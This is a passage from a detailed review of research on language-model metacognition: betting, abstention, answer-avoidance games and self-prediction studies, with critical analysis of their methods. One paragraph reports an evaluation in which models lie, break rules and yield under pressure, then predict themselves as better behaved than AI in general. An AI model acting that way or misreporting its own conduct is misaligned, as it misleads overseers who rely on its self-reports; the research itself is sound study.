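At 75% confidence, staking 0.5 earns 0.125 points on average, while staking everything earns zero on average. The experimenter can infer the subject's confidence from its stake, at least when that confidence is above 50%. This works only if the subject is risk-neutral, since a cautious subject would still stake too little.

### Betting on other models' answers

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered it, but not the answer or the model's name. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. In the control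 condition, they only made predictions. In both conditions, they learned the results after each round of 25 questions.

Each model completed three runs per condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions in each. Larger bets were more often correct:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

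Betting had less effect on the predictions themselves. They were correct 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points over the four rounds with betting and by 3 without, but the betting runs started 4 points lower.

The models never bet on their own answers, so the stakes are not direct evidence of self-knowledge. Todasco chose bettors from different companies than the models they were judging. A bettor might have estimated how hard a question would be for itself and used that as a guide, but it could also have done well by working out which models were good at mathematics. Four of the six judged models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been correct 86%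 of the time, more often than the actual bettors were. Three of the strong models answered between 98% and 100% of the numerical questions correctly, so even the 99% success rate of the largest bets doesn't require any insight into individual answers.

Large bets also succeeded more often partly because of the budget. A bettor's 150 bets in a round could not total more than its balance, which limited the average bet in the first round to about 6,700 coins. By the last round, the average balance had grown enough to allow an average bet of nearly 29,000. Predictions had become more accurate by then, so large bets would have succeeded more often even if the bettors had chosen their stakes at random within each round.

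### Betting on one's own work

A model that judges others' answers well may not judge its own as well. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared models' confidence in the same answers when the prompt attributed them to the model and when it attributed them to the user. Each question had four options, only one of them right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure of confidence, the total averaged between 135% and 243% for answers attributed to the user, and between 198% and 315% for answers attributed to the model.

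In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models bet on their own success. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. Before starting, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if the program worked and lost it $1 if not. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

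All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after seeing their failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. But its estimates did not get better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, and they fell much less than its acceptances did. Barkan and colleagues attribute the drop in acceptances largely to risk aversion.

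Caution alone can make a model look better at judging its chances. Suppose a model estimates its chances at 95% on half the contracts and 75% on the rest, when they are really 65% and 35%. If it accepts every contract with an estimate above 50%, it makes no profit on average. If it becomes more cautious and accepts only those with an estimate above 90%, it earns an average of 30 cents on each one it accepts, even though its estimates are just as overconfident as before.

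Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were consistent with their estimated chances of success, after allowing for differences in risk tolerance between models. The main problem seems to have been the estimates, since accepting is reasonable when the estimated chance of success is high.

### Five measures that hardly agree

If bets reflect a general sense of what a model knows, they should agree with its other choices. Wang tested this in MIRROR, the same benchmark that found models attempting work in their weak domains. MIRROR measures confidence in five ways, each in a new conversation:

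1. **Wagering:** the model answers and stakes 1 to 10 points, which it wins or loses.
2. **Opting out:** a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and skipping earns 1.
3. **Choosing difficulty:** the model picks a hard question, for +5 or −3 points, or an easy one, for +1 or 0.
4. **Using tools:** the model can use a calculator, search the web, ask an expert or request a review.
5. **Hedging:** the model answers freely, and software measures the length of the reply and counts its hedges and caveats.

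For each of the eight models with enough data, Wang ranked the questions by each measure, correlated every pair of rankings and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1 and between −0.06 and 0.17 for the other seven, so the measures of how hard a question was for a given model were weakly related or unrelated.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. A model might use a calculator for a sum it could do without one, or write a long reply because the subject needs one. Skipping and betting are easier to compare. A model should skip a question when its chance of being right is below 50%, and it should stake 10 points above 50% and 1 point below it, so it should stake 10 on exactly the questions it wouldn't skip. An average over all ten pairs doesn't show how closely the models followed this pattern.

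MIRROR's results on overconfidence are harder to interpret. Wang describes all 16 models as overconfident when wagering because their "MIRROR gap" averaged 0.17. This gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it doesn't take into account how much the model bets. The models were generally more accurate when betting. In a check on three of them, accuracy averaged 57% for free answers, 61% when the model also had to rate its confidence in a fixed format, and 71% when it had to bet, although the questions were not exactly the same. Asking for a bet may therefore change the performance it is supposed to measure.

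Wang also calculated calibration by treating a 10-point stake as 100% confidence. By that standard, a model that is 60% sure and correctly stakes the maximum looks badly overconfident. Wang acknowledges that the payoffs don't reward stakes that match confidence, and bases the main conclusions on other experiments.

### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a broader account of the test in which 20 models could keep or withdraw their answers and bet on them or decline. Its tasks include learning invented words, judging factual claims, understanding social situations and comparing numbers. The main measure is how much more often a model withdraws wrong answers than right ones. If it withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the difference is 30 percentage points.

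Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it had answered every question correctly on four of the five main tasks. Eight models were selective, keeping right answers more often than wrong ones by an average of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32.

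Some of these differences are based on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points when comparing numbers, but it made only two errors on 88 items (97.7% accuracy). It withdrew both, along with about 7% of its right answers. Without this task, its average would be about 26 points. GLM-5 kept nearly all its answers when judging factual claims but had a difference of 59 points on the social task, where it made five errors. Each model also saw each item only once, so some of the variation between tasks may be noise.

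The correlation between accuracy and selectivity was 0.16, which suggests that they were roughly unrelated. Cacioli nevertheless describes the two rankings as largely inverted. For instance, Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and 2nd for selectivity, while GLM-5 ranked 1st for accuracy and 9th for selectivity. Larger models were not consistently more selective either. When the models judged factual claims, selectivity rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, fell among the Qwen models and stayed about the same among the Gemma models.

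The models failed most uniformly on six trick questions. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Here the bets gave no information beyond the answers, because whatever misled the models also left them confident.

The sample questions assign no score to betting or declining, so a model can't calculate when to bet. An additional task does assign scores, and the model chooses before answering whether to answer without help, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer without help earns full credit, asking for a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions without help, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it can monitor its answers but doesn't adjust its strategy beforehand. But even a hint that guaranteed a right answer would earn only half credit, so answering without help is better whenever the chance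 of being right is above 50%. Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit this way, so it had few opportunities to gain from a hint.

### A taste for risk

Two subjects with the same confidence may bet differently because one of them dislikes risk. At 75% confidence, the monkeys' risky option earned 1.5 tokens on average, but a cautious animal might still prefer one guaranteed token. Its bets would make it look less confident than it was, and an animal that enjoyed gambling would look overconfident.

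Rhesus monkeys, the usual subjects in these experiments, seem to enjoy gambling. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, describe a 2005 study in which two monkeys chose between a medium squirt of juice and an even chance of a large or small one. The two options were worth the same on average, but the monkeys preferred the gamble. They still preferred it when the chance of the large squirt was only one in three.

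Heilbronner and Hayden attribute the monkeys' preference for risk to the design of such experiments. Each squirt of reward was about one two-thousandth of a monkey's daily fluid, the gambles came every few seconds, and the monkeys had to learn the odds from experience. When the researchers lengthened the delay between gambles to 90 seconds, the preference disappeared.

In *Risky business*, Xu and Kralik (2014) tested two monkeys with sweets or cereal, longer delays and fewer trials. The safe option always gave one piece of food, while the risky option gave either several pieces or nothing. In the first six of seven experiments, the two options were worth the same on average, but the monkeys preferred the risky one. When it gave two sweets half the time, they chose it on 70% to 87% of trials. They preferred the safe option only in the last experiment, where the risky one gave two sweets one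 time in eight, so the safe one was worth four times as much on average. Small rewards are therefore unlikely to fully explain the preference for risk, although the delays were still only about 15 seconds and the monkeys still learned from experience.

A constant taste for risk would make monkeys bet more after right and wrong answers alike, so it can't explain why they bet more after right ones. But it can make self-knowledge hard to detect if a subject bets high so often that there are few low bets to analyse. A changing taste for risk is a bigger problem. Heilbronner and Hayden report that monkeys are more likely to gamble again after a win. If an animal's accuracy also rises and falls during a session, its bets could follow its accuracy without any judgement of individual answers. Asking a language model each question in a new conversation removes this problem, but in Todasco's and Barkan's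 experiments the models could see their earlier results.

Models also differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles with known odds. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as a risk-neutral player would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not apply to other bets.

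*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini simulate people's choices between lotteries. Both models were generally more cautious than the real respondents, and their caution differed between English and Chinese prompts.

Experimenters could measure this confound directly. Before a model bets on its answers, they could offer it the same payoffs on random draws with stated chances of winning, such as 60% or 80%, and find the chance at which it switches from the safe option to the risky one. They could then compare its bets on its own answers with that switching point. They could also vary the order of the options in both tests.

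### Do points matter to a model?

Monkeys can win food by betting, but nothing happens to a language model when it loses points. Todasco lists the fictional currency as a limitation. Still, a bet only requires the model to choose as if it were trying to earn points, whether or not it wants them. Researchers can test this by changing the payoffs, because a model that chooses this way should become more cautious when mistakes lose more points.

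Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried this with ten models, all from 2025. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 points, only if it is at least 99% sure. The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

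Overconfidence explains only part of this. On a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When the researchers made these decisions for each model by applying the correct cutoff to its stated confidence, every model's average score improved. But all the averages remained below zero, the score for always abstaining, so the stated confidence was also too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also note that stated confidence may not match the uncertainty that affects a model's decisions.

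Consequences do influence models in some experiments. Ackerman's models delegated more to better teammates, and Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts after losing money. Those models had a record of past results, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues only told theirs the penalty. A record may influence models more than a stated penalty, but nobody has compared the two using the same questions and payoffs. A high bet is not evidence that a model's confidence is above the cutoff unless the model has shown that its bets respond to the payoffs.

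### Can people bet well without metacognition?

A subject that responds sensibly to the payoffs may still not be judging its own mind. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* by giving people a version of the monkeys' betting task. Participants chose the lighter of two blue patches or the one with more dots, then picked one of two shapes. Choosing one shape won them 30 points if their answer was right and lost them 30 if it was wrong. Choosing the other won or lost them 10. In a second task with the same payoffs, they answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" instead of picking a shape.

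The researchers first compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 who were not autistic. Autistic people often find it harder to work out what others are thinking, and the researchers suspected that people use the same ability to judge their own minds. Autistic participants had lower metacognitive efficiency than the others when they answered the question about confidence (0.51 against 1.45). Their efficiency was higher when they bet (1.04 against 0.60), but that difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, efficiency on one task was unrelated to efficiency on the other.

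In a second experiment, 160 adults did one of the two tasks, and half of them also had to judge the thoughts or feelings of people they heard speaking. The extra judgment reduced average efficiency from 1.52 to 0.02 for the question about confidence. For betting, the drop from 1.33 to 1.08 was not significant. In a third experiment, judging only whether the speaker was male or female had no significant effect on answers about confidence.

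Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people can bet accurately without thinking about their own minds. They suggest that an easy choice feels pleasant, and that this feeling makes a large bet more attractive. The person doesn't need to notice that the choice was easy. If people can bet this way, monkeys may too.

The evidence that betting was unaffected is weaker than the evidence that answers about confidence were affected. Efficiency varied widely between participants, and the statistical support for no difference in betting was modest. The payoffs also made betting a poor measure of confidence. The larger bet had the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and people choosing between two patches should rarely think the one they chose is less likely to be right. A risk-neutral participant would therefore have made the larger bet almost every time, so many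 of the smaller bets probably reflected caution. Nicholson and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have several metacognitive abilities and that each task may draw on different ones.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as metacognition. Nicholson and colleagues define it as representing one's own mental states, so a feeling of ease is not enough. On the broader definition, a subject that bets according to how easily it processes something is monitoring itself and acting on the result. A language model might bet more when one answer stands out strongly in its internal activity, without representing itself as confident. Researchers could give models both of Nicholson's tasks, with payoffs that favor caution up to a higher cutoff, to see whether asking about confidence changes which answers the models bet on.

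## Asking the model to avoid its own earlier answer

The Second Chance Game tests self-modelling, the ability to anticipate one's own answer, whereas passing, delegating and betting depend on judging how likely one is to be right. Ackerman shows the model a question from its baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said in order to avoid it. The game was partly inspired by planning experiments in which an animal has to anticipate a future need.

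Ackerman tells the model that it was wrong even when it was right. A perfect player would therefore change its answer to every question.

### Counting changed answers

Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, as they did in the Delegate Game. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version of the Second Chance Game, which tells the model only that its response was "lost in transmission" and that it should choose again. The change rate in this version is an estimate of how often the model would give a different answer without trying to. The measure of success is

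$$L = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $c_{\text{game}}$ and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that the model changes in each version. If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, and $L$ is 0.375. A model that always changes its answer in the game scores 1, and one that changes no more often than in the neutral version scores 0.

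Many models changed significantly more answers in the game, and newer and larger ones generally did better. But at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Results were similar across subjects (factual and scientific questions) and formats (multiple-choice and short-answer).

Grok 3 changed its short answers no more often than in the neutral version, even though the answers it volunteered while delegating had often matched its baseline answers. Apparently, it could produce its usual answer but could not use that information to give a different one.

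### Other ways to change an answer

A model could also raise its change rate without anticipating its answer. Ackerman considered three such strategies and looked for signs of each in the multiple-choice results.

The simplest strategy is to choose at random. With four options, a random choice differs from the earlier answer 75% of the time. But on questions the model got wrong at baseline, a random choice would be right only 25% of the time. All the models with raised change rates did significantly better than that, so random guessing does not explain their results.

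A model might instead choose an option to which it assigns a low probability, since it is unlikely to have given that answer before. It would then rarely choose the option that had the second-highest probability at baseline, whereas a model that predicts its first choice and picks the best remaining answer should choose that option often. If changed answers were random, one in three would be the second-ranked option. The interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives rates of 57% on GPQA and 71% on SimpleMC for GPT-4.1, and 44% and 73% for GPT-4o. In some other models, the rate was not significantly above chance.

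This result could also come from noise, because a small disturbance is most likely to change the answer from the first choice to the second when the two are close. The third strategy is to add noise deliberately, which would spread the probabilities more evenly and raise their entropy. In GPT-4.1, entropy fell by 0.39 on GPQA and 0.20 on SimpleMC, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose by 0.19 and 0.30. For most of the models whose entropy rose in the game, it did not rise in the neutral version, so the instruction to change seems to have mattered. Ackerman doubts that models can add noise on purpose, and suggests that the game's unusual prompt may simply have confused them.

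The entropy test may also reject models that do anticipate their answers. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 94%, its second 4%, and the other two 1% each. In the game, it lowers the first to 40% and raises the second to 58%. It now prefers a different answer, as it should, but its entropy has risen from 0.40 to 1.12 bits.

Ackerman applied these tests to models for which probabilities were available:

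| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | Passed every test | Passed every test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, not thinking | Passed every test | No significant rise in changes |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant rise in changes | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, thinking | Second choice not above chance | Second choice not above chance |
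| DeepSeek Chat | No significant rise in changes | Second choice not above chance |
| Claude Haiku 3 | No significant rise in changes | No significant rise in changes |

All three models that passed on both sets come from OpenAI, whose models were also the most reluctant to delegate. Ackerman suspects that post-training affects both results. The models ranked differently in the two games, which suggests that anticipating an answer and judging confidence in it are separate abilities.

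### Changing more when unsure

A person playing this game could read the question, notice which answer came to mind, and choose another. Ackerman reasons that they would repeat their earlier answer only if they weren't sure what it was. If they were certain, they would change it every time, and if they had no idea, they might pick at random from the four options and still change it 75% of the time.

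The models did the opposite. All of them changed their answers much less than 75% of the time, and they were more likely to change an answer when their baseline entropy had been high. Ackerman concludes that if the models simulate themselves at all, they do it differently from people. One speculation is that models lack an equivalent of the hippocampus, a brain region that helps mammals recall facts and simulate their own behavior.

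However, Ackerman did not run the game with people, so this comparison relies on a guess about how they would play. People might change their answers less than 75% of the time. Someone torn between two answers, and sure that the other two are wrong, would have to guess which one they gave last time. If they wanted to be right, they would choose between those two and repeat their earlier answer half the time.

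People might also repeat an answer because they don't believe the feedback. Someone certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia could know what they had said and insist on it. A model could do the same. Its confident answers are more likely to be right, so feedback telling it that they are wrong is more likely to be false. Disbelief would therefore also lead a model to change its answers more often when it was unsure. Adding an explicit instruction to choose a different answer raised change rates by only 3.0 percentage points on GPQA and 4.4 on SimpleMC, compared with a prompt that told the model it was wrong and should choose again.

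In a cleaner experiment, the prompt would ask for any option except the one the model would normally choose, without claiming that the answer was wrong. Confidence in the answer would then give the model no reason to repeat it.

### Is suppressing the likeliest answer self-modelling?

The results might have a simpler explanation. Suppose the instruction lowers the score of whichever option is ahead by 2. If the top two options score 5 and 1, the first still leads 3 to 1, and the model repeats its answer. If they score 3 and 2, the second now leads 2 to 1, and the model changes its answer. Like GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, this model would change more answers than in the neutral version, tend to switch to its second choice, and change more often when unsure.

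A fixed penalty alone doesn't explain why entropy fell in those two models. If the other two options both score 0, the penalty raises entropy in both examples. GPT-4.1 seems to have moved towards its second choice while making the remaining options less likely. But Ackerman compared entropy in the game with entropy at baseline, so the new prompt might have made the model more decisive regardless of what it was told about its answer.

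Whether a penalty of this kind counts as self-modelling depends on what it responds to. Some part of the model has to register which option is ahead, which could count as a minimal form of anticipating its answer. But that option is also the one that looks most likely to be correct. A student told that a stranger got a question wrong might suspect a trick and avoid the obvious answer, without considering what they would have said. A model could likewise respond to the word "incorrect" by avoiding the obvious answer, without anticipating its own.

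The game doesn't rely on self-reports, but counting changed answers can't distinguish between these possibilities. Ackerman suggests looking inside the models for the mechanism responsible.

### Asking for a prediction outright

A more direct test of self-modelling is to ask a model what it would answer, then compare its prediction with its behavior. These predictions are self-reports, but an experimenter can check them.

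In early work, Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs (described in Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). But when two rules applied equally well to a situation, models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that Llama had access to information about itself that GPT-4o lacked.

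Llama might have memorized facts about its own behavior during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer differently after it had learned to predict itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old answers. The researchers suggest that a model may simulate its answer and then read off the feature it was asked to predict. But their models failed to predict features of longer outputs, and the training did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge.

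In an online discussion of the paper *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a critic objected that a hypothetical question is little more than the original question reworded, so a model could process both in much the same way without considering itself. One of the researchers replied that models do poorly at the task without training, and that GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama 70B was at predicting GPT-3.5. These results make it unlikely that untrained models treat the hypothetical question as the original one, but training might teach them to.

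### Predicting without written reasoning

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction without special training. They call it policy introspection. A model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, and they define a model as introspective about a feature of its policy if it can compute that feature accurately and directly. They did not allow written reasoning, because a model could use it to write out its usual answer and copy the feature from there.

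One task was to predict a particular word of a future response, such as the second or third. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. In another task, the model saw one of its own texts and had to identify which of several similar prompts had produced it. Across the tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The difference was statistically significant, and Naphade and colleagues interpret it as privileged access. However, Lindsey notes that Song and colleagues have argued that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself.

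A third task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. The model predicted how likely it would be to choose each option if it first reasoned step by step. It also gave probabilities for the options when asked to decide at once. The researchers compared both sets of probabilities with the choices the model made after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate decisions were.

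This could reflect self-knowledge, or the model may just have become more cautious when asked about a future decision. The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes near-certainty in the wrong option. Suppose that after reasoning, the model has a 70% chance of choosing option A and a 30% chance of choosing B. An immediate decision of 99% for A would have a divergence of 1.12 bits, while a prediction of 50% for each would have only 0.12. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging, even without any information about its future reasoning.

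Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to start its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. The model became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. The researchers think introspection could develop this way in ordinary training. The result also fits the critic's objection to *Looking Inward*, because the old prompt could trigger the trained word directly if the new question includes it.

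One task tested self-knowledge without relying on self-report. The model wrote ten clues to a secret word, and a new copy of the same model had to guess it. In principle, a model that could anticipate its own guesses would write better clues for itself. But every model scored above 90%, so the task was too easy to reveal much about differences in self-knowledge.

### Predicting the effect of a different prompt

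*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) often asks how a model's behavior would change if its prompt did. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models could compare the two prompts, and both predicted that their answer would not change.

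The benchmark has nine tasks. In some, the model must estimate its accuracy, predict its full output or identify the part of a prompt that affects its answer most. Raw scores can be misleading because a model that changes its answer in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a skill score by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the overall pattern of the model's behavior. Zero means the model did no better than the dummy, and the maximum is 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

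Eight of the tasks rely on statements the model makes about its own behavior. In the ninth, the model has to edit a prompt in a way that would change its own answer, and the researchers run the edited prompt to check. This is closer to Ackerman's approach because the model has to act on its prediction. But anyone who knows how language models usually respond to misleading prompts could do well on this task too.

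Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward three small open models for accurate predictions. The training data came from about 100 public datasets and excluded the four used in the benchmark. Average skill improved in all three models, and practice on one task often helped with others. Training on longer, multi-turn conversations helped two of the models but made Qwen3-8B worse.

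The improvement did not always depend on a model predicting itself. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, but when the researchers compared Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B on the same task, each model had an advantage in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the training gave models privileged access. A model could have improved by learning how prompts generally affect language models.

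### Predicting another order of questions

Once a model has committed to an answer in one conversation, it may also have trouble predicting how it would behave in another. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, tested this informally with ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. In 40 new conversations, ten with each model, the models named the octopus as their favorite animal 37 times.

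Schwitzgebel then started 12 new conversations by asking for the model's second-favorite animal, and in 11 of them the model answered octopus. When he next asked for their favorite, the models usually named crows, ravens or the crow family. In the ten conversations where the octopus was only the second favorite, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen it if he had asked for its favorite first. Every time, the model said no or probably not. When asked how often they would name the octopus as their favorite, Grok and ChatGPT said never or almost never, and no estimate was above 30%.

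This test relies entirely on self-reports, but it doesn't require models to have real preferences. Schwitzgebel wanted a question without a correct answer, because a model can predict its answer to a factual question just by knowing the fact. Even a model with no favorites could have said that its choice depends on the order of the questions. Instead, the models gave answers that fitted what they had said earlier.

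One possible defense is that "you" refers only to the speaker in the current conversation. The first question might create a speaker who really does prefer crows, so there would be no mistake. Schwitzgebel replies that this speaker should then have said it wouldn't have existed if the first question had been different. The test is small and covers only a few models, but the error was consistent. It suggests that a model may predict its answer to a new prompt and still fail to set aside what it has just said.

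### Knowledge of oneself or of AI models in general

Even an accurate prediction may contain little information about the model that made it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 model configurations and nine evaluations of behavior such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. The study measured how often each model behaved this way in different situations and asked it to predict these rates. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did, and how often depended on the subject.

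Across all the evaluations, the average correlation between models' predictions of their own behavior and their actual behavior was only 0.04 when they saw a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior more closely, with a correlation of 0.35. The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they differed from one another.

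When models saw only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not significantly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Zeng and colleagues checked for a similar problem by updating the correct answers during training, and found no significant difference in the results. They trained on much narrower questions, which may be easier to learn without changing a model's overall behavior.

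These findings do not rule out self-modelling in the Second Chance Game. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to predict its answer to a single prompt more easily than its general tendencies, because the computation that produces the answer already contains the relevant information. No single computation contains how often a model lies or gives in across many situations. A model could therefore predict its answer to one multiple-choice question even if it predicts its general tendencies poorly.

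Their comparison with AI agents in general would be useful in Ackerman's game too. Half the prompts could tell the model that its own hidden answer was wrong, and the other half that another AI system's hidden answer was wrong. If the model avoided its own baseline answer equally often under both prompts, it would probably be avoiding whatever looked most obvious. If it avoided that answer more often when the prompt referred to its own answer, that would be better evidence of self-modelling, especially on questions where the two systems had given different answers.

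## Changing a model's internal confidence and watching what it does

When a model passes on the questions it is least sure of, an unmeasured surface cue in the questions could cause both its uncertainty and its choices. Experimenters can rule this out by changing the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, because no feature of the question can then explain a change in the model's choices. Cai and colleagues used a similar method when they disrupted monkeys' brain activity with magnetic pulses. In language models, experimenters can use activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and can raise or lower a signal. But they have to make sure that steering changes confidence and not something else, such as a tendency to choose a particular response.

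Kumaran and colleagues used both correlation and intervention in a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They based it on research in which animals decide whether to take a test or wait for a reward. In one such experiment, which Kumaran describes in the follow-up study on commitment, a rodent judges which smell in a mixture is dominant, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial.

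The researchers divide such decisions into two stages. The subject first forms confidence in its answer, then compares that confidence with a threshold. A rat might give up early because its confidence is low or its threshold is high. The study measures confidence and abstention in Phases 1 and 2, changes the confidence in Phase 3, and changes the threshold in Phase 4.

### Predicting when a model will abstain

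In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. To correct for overconfidence, they raised the softmax temperature, using 1,000 other questions to find the value that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. At GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1, an option that scores 8 points above each of the other three has a calibrated probability of about 70%, compared with a raw probability of 99.9%.

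In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with the option to abstain. The prompt included the warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, a small improvement for so much abstention. If its underlying accuracy was the same as in Phase 1, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

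To find out how abstention depended on confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence from Phase 1, between 0 and 1, and the two coefficients are fitted to the data. If $\beta_C$ is negative, the chance of abstaining falls along an S-shaped curve as confidence rises. The confidence at which the model abstains half the time is its indifference point, $-\beta_0/\beta_C$. The softness of the threshold is $1/|\beta_C|$, and a small softness means that the model switches abruptly from abstaining to answering.

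GPT-4o had an indifference point of about 77% and a softness of 20 percentage points. On this curve, it abstains 73% of the time when it is 57% confident, half the time when it is 77% confident, and still 27% of the time when it is 97% confident. The other models had similarly soft thresholds, but in different places:

| Model | Questions declined | Indifference point | Softness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
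| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 18 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 20 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 18 |

The exact indifference point for GPT-4o is doubtful. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients (2.746 and −4.871) put it at 56%. With several other predictors included, the coefficients put it at about 77% for an average question. Those other predictors had little effect on abstention, so including them should hardly have moved the indifference point. The softness is about the same with or without them.

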